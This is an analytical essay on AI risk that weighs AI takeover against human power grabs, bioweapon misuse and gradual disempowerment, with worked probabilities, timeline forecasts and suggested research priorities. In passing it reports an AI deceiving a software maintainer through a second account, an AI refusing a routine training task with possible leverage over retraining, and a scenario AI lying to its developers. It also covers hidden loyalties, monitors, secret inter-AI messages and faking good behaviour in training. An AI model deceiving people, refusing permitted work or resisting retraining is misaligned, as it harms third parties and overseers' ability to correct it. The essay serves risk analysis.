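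Some safety work largely avoids the problem. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behavior stable on unusual or hostile inputs, which makes the model harder to trick without making it easier to redirect. AI control uses monitoring and restrictions to get safe work out of a model that may be hostile, so it doesn't depend on the model's obedience. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose a research program, worst-case AI safety, to look for more ways to prevent takeover without inventing finer controls over AI. They also favor better governance, because using it to reduce one of these risks rarely increases the other.

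Partial alignment might help too. AI could be aligned enough not to take over, but too unreliable for a long campaign of conquest. But it could also follow orders well enough to carry out one catastrophic attack and still be misaligned enough to take over later.

### AI weaker than AGI

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define AGI as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They say only that the same tradeoff might exist for current systems, with less severe risks on both sides.

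The argument does seem to apply to power grabs that use weaker AI. A president with a few battalions of robots needs them to obey, even if they are no cleverer than ordinary soldiers. The argument applies much less to biological weapons, because an attacker mainly needs correct answers to a series of questions and doesn't need the AI to pursue the plan for months. The errors Claude Mythos 5.1 made in Anthropic's tests were failures of competence, which more loyalty to its user would not have corrected. Developers want their models to refuse to help with such weapons, so aligning a model more closely with its developer's intent should make this misuse harder.

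This difference could shrink as AI gets better at working alone. If an attacker could give an AI a dangerous objective and leave it to do the rest, it would matter a great deal whether the AI stuck to that objective. For now, the tradeoff is more useful for predicting whether people or AI will seize power first than for predicting whether an engineered pandemic will come before either.

### AI that serves its user or has values of its own

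AI companies already face a version of this choice. In an August 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Ryan Greenblatt said that OpenAI's public strategy is closer to building AI that does what its user wants, within limits. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, comes closer to giving the model values of its own.

Greenblatt would prefer AI that represents its user as a lawyer represents a client, with some restrictions. An AI with long-term aims might seek power because it believed that doing so would make the world better. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to take part in power grabs or an AI takeover, but Greenblatt worries that training could instill long-term aims more deeply than these prohibitions.

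If an AI has values of its own, its misalignment can also be harder to recognize. According to Greenblatt, Claude often refuses to train a version of another AI to help with any request, although this is a natural task for Anthropic to give it. Staff could see the refusal as a failure of alignment or as Claude acting on its principles, as intended. If Claude refused to retrain itself at a company where AI did most of the work, it might have considerable leverage over the people in charge.

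But Greenblatt shares Davidson's worry that a government staffed by AI that always serves its user would lose the check that human officials provide. He is not sure that giving AI values would restore this check, because the most powerful users could override those values, in which case the constitution would restrain ordinary people but not governments.

If he is right, giving AI its own values raises the risk of AI takeover and does little to protect against the people best placed to stage a coup. Those values would protect better if a president needed a company's help to remove them, because the company's staff could refuse or make the demand public.

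### Whether a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover

When Tom Davidson presented Forethought's study of coups on an online forum, he wrote that preventing coups would be important even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter replied that this doesn't follow if a human takeover prevents an AI takeover. Much of the danger from misaligned AI comes from developers racing each other, and a ruler who had already taken power could stop the race. In that case, a human takeover might be the best possible outcome, and preventing coups could do harm.

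Suppose a future without any takeover is worth 100 points, a future after a human takeover is worth 90, and a future after an AI takeover is worth nothing. Raising the chance of human takeover by one percentage point lowers the chance of other outcomes by the same amount. If a fifth of those outcomes are AI takeovers and the rest are futures without takeover, the change loses 0.08 points from the futures without takeover and gains 0.18 from the AI takeovers, so expected value rises by 0.1 points. On these values, a higher chance of human takeover raises expected value whenever more than 10% of the outcomes it replaces are AI takeovers.

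Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the study, answered that successful coups would mostly replace futures with no takeover. Plotters have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they can't easily use people to supervise it, since most people oppose the plan. Misaligned AI would therefore have an excellent chance to keep the power for itself. If the AI hands the power to the plotters instead, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. If only 5% of the replaced outcomes were AI takeovers, the benefit would be 0.05 points against the same harm of 0.1, and the world would end up worse off.

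A made-up example shows how the share could get that low. Imagine 100 coups in which the plotters rely on AI. In 80 of them the AI is aligned and gives the plotters power. In the other 20 the AI is misaligned, and it keeps power in 15 and hands it to the plotters in 5. People end up in charge in 85 cases, but only 5 of those, or about 6%, involve AI that might otherwise have taken over. The coups may also have caused some of the 15 AI takeovers, because some of those AIs might never have had such a good chance without the plotters' help.

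Another participant doubted that a successful coup would be such good evidence of alignment, because misaligned AI might help a human leader take over the United States and stay in power while the AI gathered more power for itself. A world that allowed a coup would also have failed to prevent something almost nobody wants, so it would probably have neglected basic alignment work too. This objection weakens Finnveden's inference, but it doesn't support the commenter's argument either, because if AI is badly misaligned when the coup happens, the coup may only postpone an AI takeover.

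A coup in one country would not necessarily stop other countries from racing. Finnveden thought AI capable of staging a coup would already be very powerful, so a country with a large lead could soon end the international race too. He agreed that this would not work in a close race. With the best Chinese models only months behind in late 2026, a new American dictator might well have had to keep racing.

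The prospect of a takeover could also lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that countries might attack a rival to stop it from gaining decisive power through AGI. AI could also make nuclear war more likely by helping a country find its enemy's missiles and submarines. An enemy that expected to lose its weapons in a first strike would have a reason to use them early.

Davidson thought measures against coups would usually reduce the risk of AI takeover too. Alignment audits can reveal hidden loyalties, whether a plotter or a misaligned AI put them there, and better security makes it harder for either to tamper with a model. Plotters also tend to make AI more dangerous, because they might train it to fool auditors, rush it into the army without safeguards, or follow plans they don't understand. He thought merging AI development into a single project might be an exception, and guessed that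 it would make human takeover more likely and misalignment less likely.

These effects could easily matter more than whether a coup forestalls an AI takeover. Suppose that lowering the chance of a human takeover by one percentage point raises the chance of an AI takeover by 0.1 points, because some human takeovers would have forestalled one. An audit that lowered the chance of a human takeover by that much would still be worthwhile if it also directly reduced the chance of an AI takeover by more than 0.1 points.

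### Which kind of takeover would be worse

The commenter's argument depends on human takeover being much less bad than AI takeover. Davidson leans toward the opposite view in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he first published in January 2025. He considers current models kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded human selfishness, and people still benefit from it, while developers try to reward AI only for behaving well. Developers can also monitor AI far more closely than society monitors people.

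But the comparison should be between the people and AIs that would seize power, since an average person or AI might not. Suppose nine out of ten AIs would govern better than any human, and the tenth cared nothing for people. If only the tenth would take over, the kindness of the other nine would be irrelevant. Davidson accepts that a takeover would be evidence that alignment had failed. He thinks it would mainly show that the AI was unwilling to accept human control, and would be weaker evidence of what it wanted to do with the world. The people most likely to seize power are also worse than average, and they may be vengeful or sadistic in ways that AI probably would not be.

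The Forethought essay also gives reasons for doubt. A completely secure ruler would have less to gain from mistreating people. Future AI may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and it might fill the future with things that have almost no value to humans.

The most serious objection in the comments on the essay's forum version is that the argument works only if alignment is easy. Another commenter credited this objection to a participant called evhub, who, like Greenblatt, expected more training based on results to make alignment harder. Any sufficiently capable AI might also behave well during training, whatever its goals, if it knew that developers would otherwise change it. Its apparent kindness would then be weak evidence of how it would behave in power.

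Most AI takeovers would happen in worlds where alignment is hard, which strengthens this objection. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and AI takes over in 5% of the easy worlds and 45% of the hard ones. Then 90% of AI takeovers happen in the hard worlds. Even if Davidson is right about the easy worlds, his argument covers only the other 10% of takeovers.

Events since 2025 have also made the apparent kindness of AI less reassuring. Greenblatt told Patel about a UK AI Security Institute test in which Anthropic's Mythos tried to add malicious code to someone else's software project. When the project's maintainer refused, Mythos created a second account and used it to insist that the code was harmless. Nobody had asked Mythos to deceive the maintainer, and it apparently did so to help with the task.

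The commenters also argued about extinction. Most of what people want involves other people, if only their fear or admiration, so a human ruler would probably keep some of them alive, while an AI might not need anyone. One commenter replied that no ruler has ever been able to do without other people, and that a dictator with advanced AI might find artificial companions more satisfying. This is possible, but a human dictatorship still seems less likely than an AI takeover to lead to extinction. Survivors would have some chance of regaining their freedom, though a smaller one if the dictator used AI to avoid dying.

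The next table combines the two uncertainties and shows how the value of the future changes, on the same 100-point scale, when the chance of human takeover rises by one percentage point.

| How bad human takeover is | 5% of replaced outcomes are AI takeovers | 20% are AI takeovers | 50% are AI takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as bad as AI takeover | Loses 0.05 | Gains 0.1 | Gains 0.4 |
| Half as bad | Loses 0.45 | Loses 0.3 | No change |
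| Equally bad | Loses 0.95 | Loses 0.8 | Loses 0.5 |

A human takeover would help only if it were much less bad than an AI takeover and prevented one fairly often. Davidson's essay doesn't establish that the two are equally bad, but someone who thought a human takeover was at least half as bad would have little reason to welcome it, because it would have to prevent an AI takeover more than half the time to do more good than harm.

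### Treating people and AI as one coalition

It may be impossible to tell whether people or AI are in charge of a takeover. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) proposes replacing the distinction between misuse and misalignment with the idea of "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to gain power illegitimately. He argues that once AI can act by itself, misusing it will mostly mean telling it to go and do something. After that first instruction, its behavior may look the same as if it had chosen the goal itself.

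Defenders would need many of the same tools whether the threat came from an AI itself or from people misusing it. A company that monitors its AI for signs of rebellion can use similar systems to monitor its users. Finding an AI that plans to turn on its developers is much like finding one in which a plotter has hidden a trigger for bad behavior. Stopping AIs from sending each other secret messages that make them misbehave is similar to stopping a person from tricking a model into breaking its rules.

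Ngo thinks the size of a coalition often matters more than who leads it. Freely available advanced models might help terrorists build biological weapons. But a state with a weapons program would have advanced AI anyway, and they might help everyone else defend against that state. Likewise, a misaligned AI on a server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that operates throughout a major army.

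Which kind of takeover comes first is partly a matter of definition. Finnveden raised the case of a leader who stages a coup and believes he is in charge, while the AI that helped him is almost certain to take control later. Historians could call this a human takeover followed by an AI takeover, or a single AI takeover with a human figurehead, but the danger is the same.

Such alliances may also shorten the lead that human power grabs have over AI takeover. A misaligned AI with a president on its side could use the president's authority and operate in the open, so it might need considerably less ability to succeed than it would alone. Estimates that assume an AI has no human allies may therefore put the first AI takeover too late.

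How to stop the coalition still depends on who leads it. The threat of prison may persuade a general not to join a coup, but it won't deter an AI. Developers can retrain a misaligned AI if they detect the misalignment in time. Ngo's proposal also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which needs no coalition.

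## How timelines change the order and the priorities

Gradual disempowerment takes time, though it needs no coalition. Companies have to replace workers, governments have to find revenue elsewhere, and people have to forget how to do the work themselves. An AI takeover depends much less on how many years pass, because it becomes possible whenever AI is capable enough, whether in 2027 or 2047. The order therefore depends on when AI reaches that level and how quickly it gets there from roughly human ability.

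### Time-driven and capability-driven risks

The risk of misuse also builds up over time. If several groups try to start a pandemic every year, they get ten times as many attempts in ten years as in one. Leaders who remove checks on their power one by one also need years, as Chávez did. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *Against racing to AGI* cites, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such dangers state risks, because they add up for as long as the world stays in a certain state. He contrasted them with step risks, which come from making a particular change. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across it twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

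Few AI dangers depend only on time or only on how capable AI is. Misuse attempts accumulate over time, and better models make each one more likely to succeed. Power grabs are the hardest to classify. A president who gradually replaces civil servants with loyal AI mainly needs time. An executive who hides loyalties in a model mainly needs AI that can do AI research and fool auditors. A leader who wants a robot army needs both capable AI and time, since someone has to invent the robots and then build thousands of them.

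A fast takeoff leaves fewer years for the risks that depend on how much time passes, but it can still start late. Suppose AI goes from human level to superintelligence in three months. If that happens in 2027, nearly all soldiers, officials and workers will still be human. If it happens in 2034, terrorists will have had seven more years to attempt an attack, and armies may have bought enough robots for a president or a misaligned AI to seize. Defenders will also have had seven more years to prepare, but they'll have just as little time to react once the takeoff begins.

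### A worked example

Suppose the time-driven risks together have a 1% chance (an invented figure) of causing a catastrophe each year until AI automates AI research, and misaligned AI then has a one-time 25% chance of taking over. The 25% is Greenblatt's guess for AI at that level when companies take no special precautions.

If the risk of an early catastrophe is 1% a year and automation is seven years away, the chance that one happens before automation is 6.8% (1 − 0.99^7). If automation is one year away, the chance is 1%. An AI takeover comes first in a quarter of the remaining cases, which is 23.3% of all cases with a seven-year wait and 24.8% with a one-year wait. A takeover is therefore about 3.4 times as likely as an early catastrophe to come first if automation takes seven years, and about 25 times as likely if it takes one.

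The two would be equally likely if the early risks totaled 20%, because a quarter of the remaining 80% is also 20%. Reaching that total would take a hazard rate of 20% a year over one year, or about 3.1% a year over seven.

Existing estimates fall on both sides of 3.1% a year. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or about 4.6% a year, but their definition of catastrophe included attacks that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, whatever its cause, at 0.3%. If automation is seven years away, the answer therefore depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. If it is one year away, the figure to compare with is 20% a year, and both estimates are far below that.

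To separate the date of automation from the speed of takeoff, suppose the early risks triple to 3% a year once AI automates AI research, because criminals and ambitious politicians then have much better AI. Suppose also the 25% chance of AI takeover comes only with superintelligence.

| AI automates AI research after | Superintelligence follows after | Early catastrophe comes first | AI takeover comes first |
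|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 months | 1.8% | 24.6% |
| 1 year | 6 years | 17.5% | 20.6% |
| 7 years | 3 months | 7.5% | 23.1% |
| 7 years | 6 years | 22.4% | 19.4% |

An early catastrophe is more than twice as likely if AI automates research soon and superintelligence follows slowly as it is if automation comes late and superintelligence follows quickly. Someone who expects AI to automate research in 2027 therefore doesn't have to expect an AI takeover to be the first catastrophe. The years between automation and superintelligence could be the worst period for misuse, because AI would already be very capable and people would still be directing it.

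### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is power grabs that become possible once AI is capable enough. Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is about 10%. If all of that risk came when AI automated AI research, it would add 9.9 percentage points in the one-year case and 9.3 in the seven-year case. Power grabs would then outweigh all the time-driven risks in both cases. But if plotters had to wait for the army to buy robots, some of the risk would come later, possibly after an AI takeover.

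The 25% also shouldn't be the same in both cases. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have only half as long with each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. They can therefore do less safety work at every level of ability. The risk of misalignment also depends partly on time, but more time should reduce it.

This is part of the case for a deliberate slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, for the major powers to agree to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. The plan is meant to reduce several dangers, including loss of control, concentrated power and mass unemployment. In the example, waiting ten years instead of one would raise the early risks from 1% to 9.6%, but the total risk would still fall if the extra time cut the chance of AI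 takeover from 25% to below about 18%. A smaller cut would be enough if humanity could recover from most early catastrophes.

Takeover risk might also come sooner and rise more gradually than the example assumes. Paul Christiano, who has joined OpenAI's board, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He puts the chance over three years near 50%, assuming AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026). A constant 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years. To reach 50%, the annual risk would have to average about 25% in the second and third years.

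Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, also gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI could within a year be powerful enough to overthrow the government. If a takeover requires AI of that kind, his figures imply that one would happen in about 30% of the cases where it became possible, which is close to Greenblatt's 25%. These are the judgments of two people who both work in AI safety, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

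Time-driven risks are probably harder to forecast. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have a much worse record on politics, geopolitics and culture. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots that would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions were wrong. A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is therefore little reason to trust someone's estimate of how quickly institutions will decay.

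### Two endings from the same beginning

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company automates AI research during 2027. Its AI develops goals of its own and lies about research that could expose them. The company discovers the lie when China is only months behind, and has to decide whether to continue or go back to a weaker model.

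In the race ending, the AI uses the rivalry with China to persuade people to deploy it throughout the government and army. After the United States builds many robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. This is an AI takeover, even though people usually associate biological weapons with misuse.

In the slowdown ending, the government combines the leading projects and brings in outside researchers. The combined project switches to AI whose reasoning people can read, and eventually builds an aligned superintelligence. But the superintelligence is aligned with a committee of company leaders and government officials, which gains control over humanity's future and, in the story, mostly uses it well. This counts as a power grab if the committee had no legitimate authority to take that much power, but either way everyone else depends on the committee's goodwill.

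In AI 2027, AI takeover comes first if alignment fails, and concentrated human power comes first if it succeeds. Neither ending includes a pandemic started by terrorists or a long decline in workers' influence, because there isn't enough time for either. The endings don't show how likely these outcomes are. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful path. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later.

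### A race between three kinds of progress

Andrew Critch thinks AI safety researchers concentrate too much on aligning single systems. In an online debate about his work, one participant described the future as a race between advances in AI capabilities, researchers' progress in aligning one system with one user, and society's progress in aligning all its AI systems with people in general.

If work on aligning individual AI systems falls behind their capabilities, AI serves nobody and takes over. If that work keeps up but work on aligning AI with society doesn't, a small part of the population could gain absolute power, perhaps after wars between rival groups. AI serves humanity as a whole only if both keep up. In the slowdown ending, researchers align a single system just in time, but work on aligning AI with society has hardly begun.

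The number of powerful systems also affects the outcome. The same participant suggested that if strong AI requires an enormous investment and one project gets far ahead, whoever controls its system will have all the power. Preventing this would require either designing the system to answer to everyone or controlling access to it very securely. If strong AI is cheaper and many people have it, companies and governments with more capital could still use it to gain power until everyone else became irrelevant. A fast takeoff makes a single dominant project more likely, and with it a sudden takeover by people or AI, while a slow takeoff leaves more time for power to concentrate gradually.

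Another participant asked why a group that already had absolute power would use a technique for aligning AI with everyone. This question is a serious objection to treating the problem as technical research. Even if researchers invented an excellent way to combine millions of people's wishes, someone would still have to make the most powerful people adopt it. That work is mostly political, and it would have to happen while those people still needed others' consent.

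### When AI might automate AI research

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose to rely on alone over employing the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress of the group, but gave only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

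Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste (its ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing) gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the current speed-up, the median date was February 2027. Several of these methods depend on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

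The main reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of this by November was less than 4%.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. A July update raised this to about 75%, and by November the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but the forecasts changed a lot in nine months and could change again.

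### The case for slower change

The strongest objection is that AI could surpass every human at AI research and still not surpass them at everything else, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. An AI can test many ideas about AI on the company's own computers. But to become an expert at running a factory or negotiating a treaty, it may need data from the outside world, which could take years to collect. METR's study covers only AI research, so it provides no evidence that AI will quickly surpass humans at everything else once it has automated that research.

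Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. According to a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of that computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

Researchers' reports of enormous personal speed-ups seem too high as well. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each of them seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. However, GPT-5.2 was already useful, so this figure understates how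 much AI helps compared with having none.

Internal company data gives another reason for doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with the length of the real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolations from METR's tests predicted tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as those Google reported. The original scenario in *AI 2027* was off by a factor of more than 100. Messy work is evidently much harder for AI than the tests suggest.

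*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has sped up but that each further unit of progress has cost more than the last. If good ideas keep getting harder to find, the added difficulty might cancel out the advantage of automated researchers. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from getting sums wrong to solving a famous open problem in about three years. In both fields, AI can check its answers and practice thousands of times.

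The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that someone can clearly specify. Many companies already use AI to write nearly all their code, but they still need software engineers and release products only moderately faster. Narayanan welcomes the bottleneck because it gives the people who connect the tasks chances to notice problems and stay in control. He thinks a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

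These arguments are good reasons to put the odds of superintelligence by the end of 2027 below 50%. They are weaker reasons to think automated AI research is a long way off, especially since most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd found that someone would have forecast well by taking what AI company leaders predicted for the next six months and expecting it within six to 18 months instead.

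Even the skeptics give high probabilities. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If early risks were 1% a year, they would total about 13% by then, nearly twice the total in the seven-year case.

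Different skeptical claims about AI, if true, would reduce the risk of different catastrophes. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three predictions that people often combine: that AI will soon speed up its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform society almost at once. If only the first is right, we get the early automation and slow takeoff in the table above, with plenty of time for misuse. If only the third is wrong, gradual disempowerment will still be slow, but an AI takeover may be fast, since an AI could seize power without first transforming the economy.

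### Why the first risk may not deserve the most work

The best use of another researcher or another million dollars depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how likely it is, and how much the extra work would reduce the risk. A catastrophe's place in the order matters mainly because it sets the deadline for preventing it. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion could easily come before an AI takeover, but humanity would recover from it, and software companies and banks already spend heavily to prevent such attacks.

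In *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith calls AI-assisted biological attack the most pressing issue facing humanity. He cites the recent wave of cyberattacks as evidence that many people would be willing to carry one out. That comparison is weak, because most hackers want money or secrets, and a pandemic would provide neither. But one successful group would be enough to start a pandemic, which could kill millions of people before anyone built superintelligence. Early work on biosecurity is therefore worthwhile even for someone who considers AI takeover the larger danger.

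A later danger can need work sooner if preparing for it takes longer. If a danger is three years away and the law to address it takes three years to pass, someone has to start on the law today. Work on a danger one year away can wait eleven months if a company can fix the problem in one month and the date is reliable. Forethought applies this reasoning to coups, arguing that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help plotters.

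Faster AI progress does little to speed up laws and treaties, as *Against racing to AGI* also argues. So if timelines are short, the only useful measures are those that a few companies and officials can carry out themselves.

### How few people work on power grabs

MacAskill estimated in an online discussion that people in the AI safety and effective altruism communities devote roughly 10 to 100 times as much money and labor, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to extreme concentration of human power through AI. The estimate is rough and leaves out courts, journalists and democracy organizations, which have worked against power grabs for much longer, though few of them know how to look for a hidden loyalty in an AI model.

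Some people in the field apparently want to change this. MacAskill surveyed attendees at a summit on existential risk and asked where they would send a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of the summit's attendees.

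One more person can do more good in a small field than in a large one, even if the small field addresses a smaller risk. If each doubling of effort removes the same fraction of any risk, the benefit of one more person is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the number of people already working on it. If AI takeover has a 25% chance, and human takeover has a 10% chance and is half as bad, the sizes of the two risks are 25 and 5.

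If 1,000 people work on AI takeover and 100 on human takeover, one more person would do twice as much good on human takeover as on AI takeover. If only 10 work on human takeover, one more person would do 20 times as much good there. The best division would be five people on AI takeover for every one on human takeover. That would still put most people on AI takeover, but the ratio would be much lower than MacAskill's estimate of the current one.

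The assumption about doubling could be wrong. A tiny field may lack experienced people to supervise newcomers, or its problems may be too political for researchers to solve. Gradual disempowerment is a likely example. Few people work on it, but nobody has found a remedy that clearly works, so a second hundred researchers might add little to the work of the first. A small group that finds out which remedies are possible would still be very valuable, and its results could justify a larger one.

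### Measures that reduce several risks

Uncertainty about the order matters less for measures that help against several catastrophes. Audits for hidden loyalties are among the best, because the same search can uncover an executive's plot or an AI's own plans. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and its training code. That makes changes harder to hide, since a plotter would have to falsify all three consistently.

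Information security helps against even more of these risks. It keeps terrorists from stealing a model and removing its safeguards, and it keeps rival states from catching up by theft. Forethought adds that it must also protect models from the company's own senior executives, who would otherwise have the best opportunity to create a secretly loyal model.

Patel reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If China stole a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher if a company built one soon.

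Strong security takes a long time to build, which is a problem if the danger is a year away. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level security scale, where a company at level five can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level four or five. Without a pause, companies would probably have to rely on partial protection during the most dangerous period.

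Security can also increase the risk of a power grab. A company might protect its best model by letting only the chief executive and a few trusted colleagues use it, but that exclusive access makes a coup easier. Forethought therefore wants companies to share capabilities with several independent groups and to tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power. Companies can disclose a model's abilities and who uses it while keeping its weights secret.

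The ability to stop helps with nearly every other priority. *Against racing to AGI* explains that much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous. If a test reveals that a model is plotting against its developers, but competition forces the company to release it anyway, the test achieves little. Plans for a slowdown make every such test more useful, whether it checks for a hidden loyalty, a takeover plan or the ability to design a pathogen.

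Of these measures, only a slowdown does much about gradual disempowerment, by postponing it. A perfectly secure and loyal AI can still take someone's job, so people who expect a slow takeoff need separate work on taxes, elections and the automation of government.

### Dividing effort under one year and ten

The table below shows one reasonable way to divide the people and money available for preventing AI catastrophes, depending on how soon AI automates AI research. The shares are based on judgment rather than calculation.

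| Work | One year away | Ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning, testing and monitoring AI | 40% | 30% |
| Protecting models and research secrets | 15% | 10% |
| Making a slowdown possible | 15% | 10% |
| Preventing power grabs | 15% | 15% |
| Preventing pandemics and cyberattacks | 10% | 20% |
| Preserving people's influence over the economy and the state | 5% | 15% |

With one year left, alignment researchers would mostly have to improve existing methods, such as monitoring models for sabotage and checking whether they behave differently during tests. Basic research on how minds form goals would probably come too late, unless AI finished it. With ten years, that research could be the most valuable part of the field.

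The share for power grabs stays the same, but the work depends on how much time there is. In one year, companies could forbid secret training runs and require several people to approve any change to a model's loyalties. Governments could buy military AI from more than one supplier. Ten years would be enough to pass laws, train inspectors and test how courts would handle an illegal order to an AI.

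Biosecurity deserves a larger share of resources when the timeline is longer. One year is enough to restrict dangerous model features and buy protective equipment that factories already make. New vaccine plants and a worldwide system for detecting outbreaks take much longer, and the extra years of risk make them more valuable. Work to preserve people's economic and political influence also deserves a larger share, since ten years could be long enough for AI to replace much of the workforce.

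Nobody knows which column applies. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. He puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below even. A company that spent its whole safety budget on emergency measures for 2027 would therefore be more likely than not to reach 2028 with the danger still ahead and none of that budget left.

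Suppose the short and long timelines are equally likely. One measure takes six months and removes 2 percentage points of risk on either timeline. Another takes five years and removes 3 points, but only the long timeline leaves time to finish it. On average the quick measure removes 2 points and the slow one 1.5, so the quick one should come first. If 2027 ends without automated AI research, the slow measure becomes the better choice, because it could start in 2028 and still finish with several years to spare.

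Moving people between fields is harder than moving money. A virologist would need years to become a good alignment researcher, which is too long if the timeline is one year. She should then usually stay in biosecurity and choose the projects that will produce results soonest, while new recruits and uncommitted funds should go to whichever risks look most pressing given the evidence about timelines.
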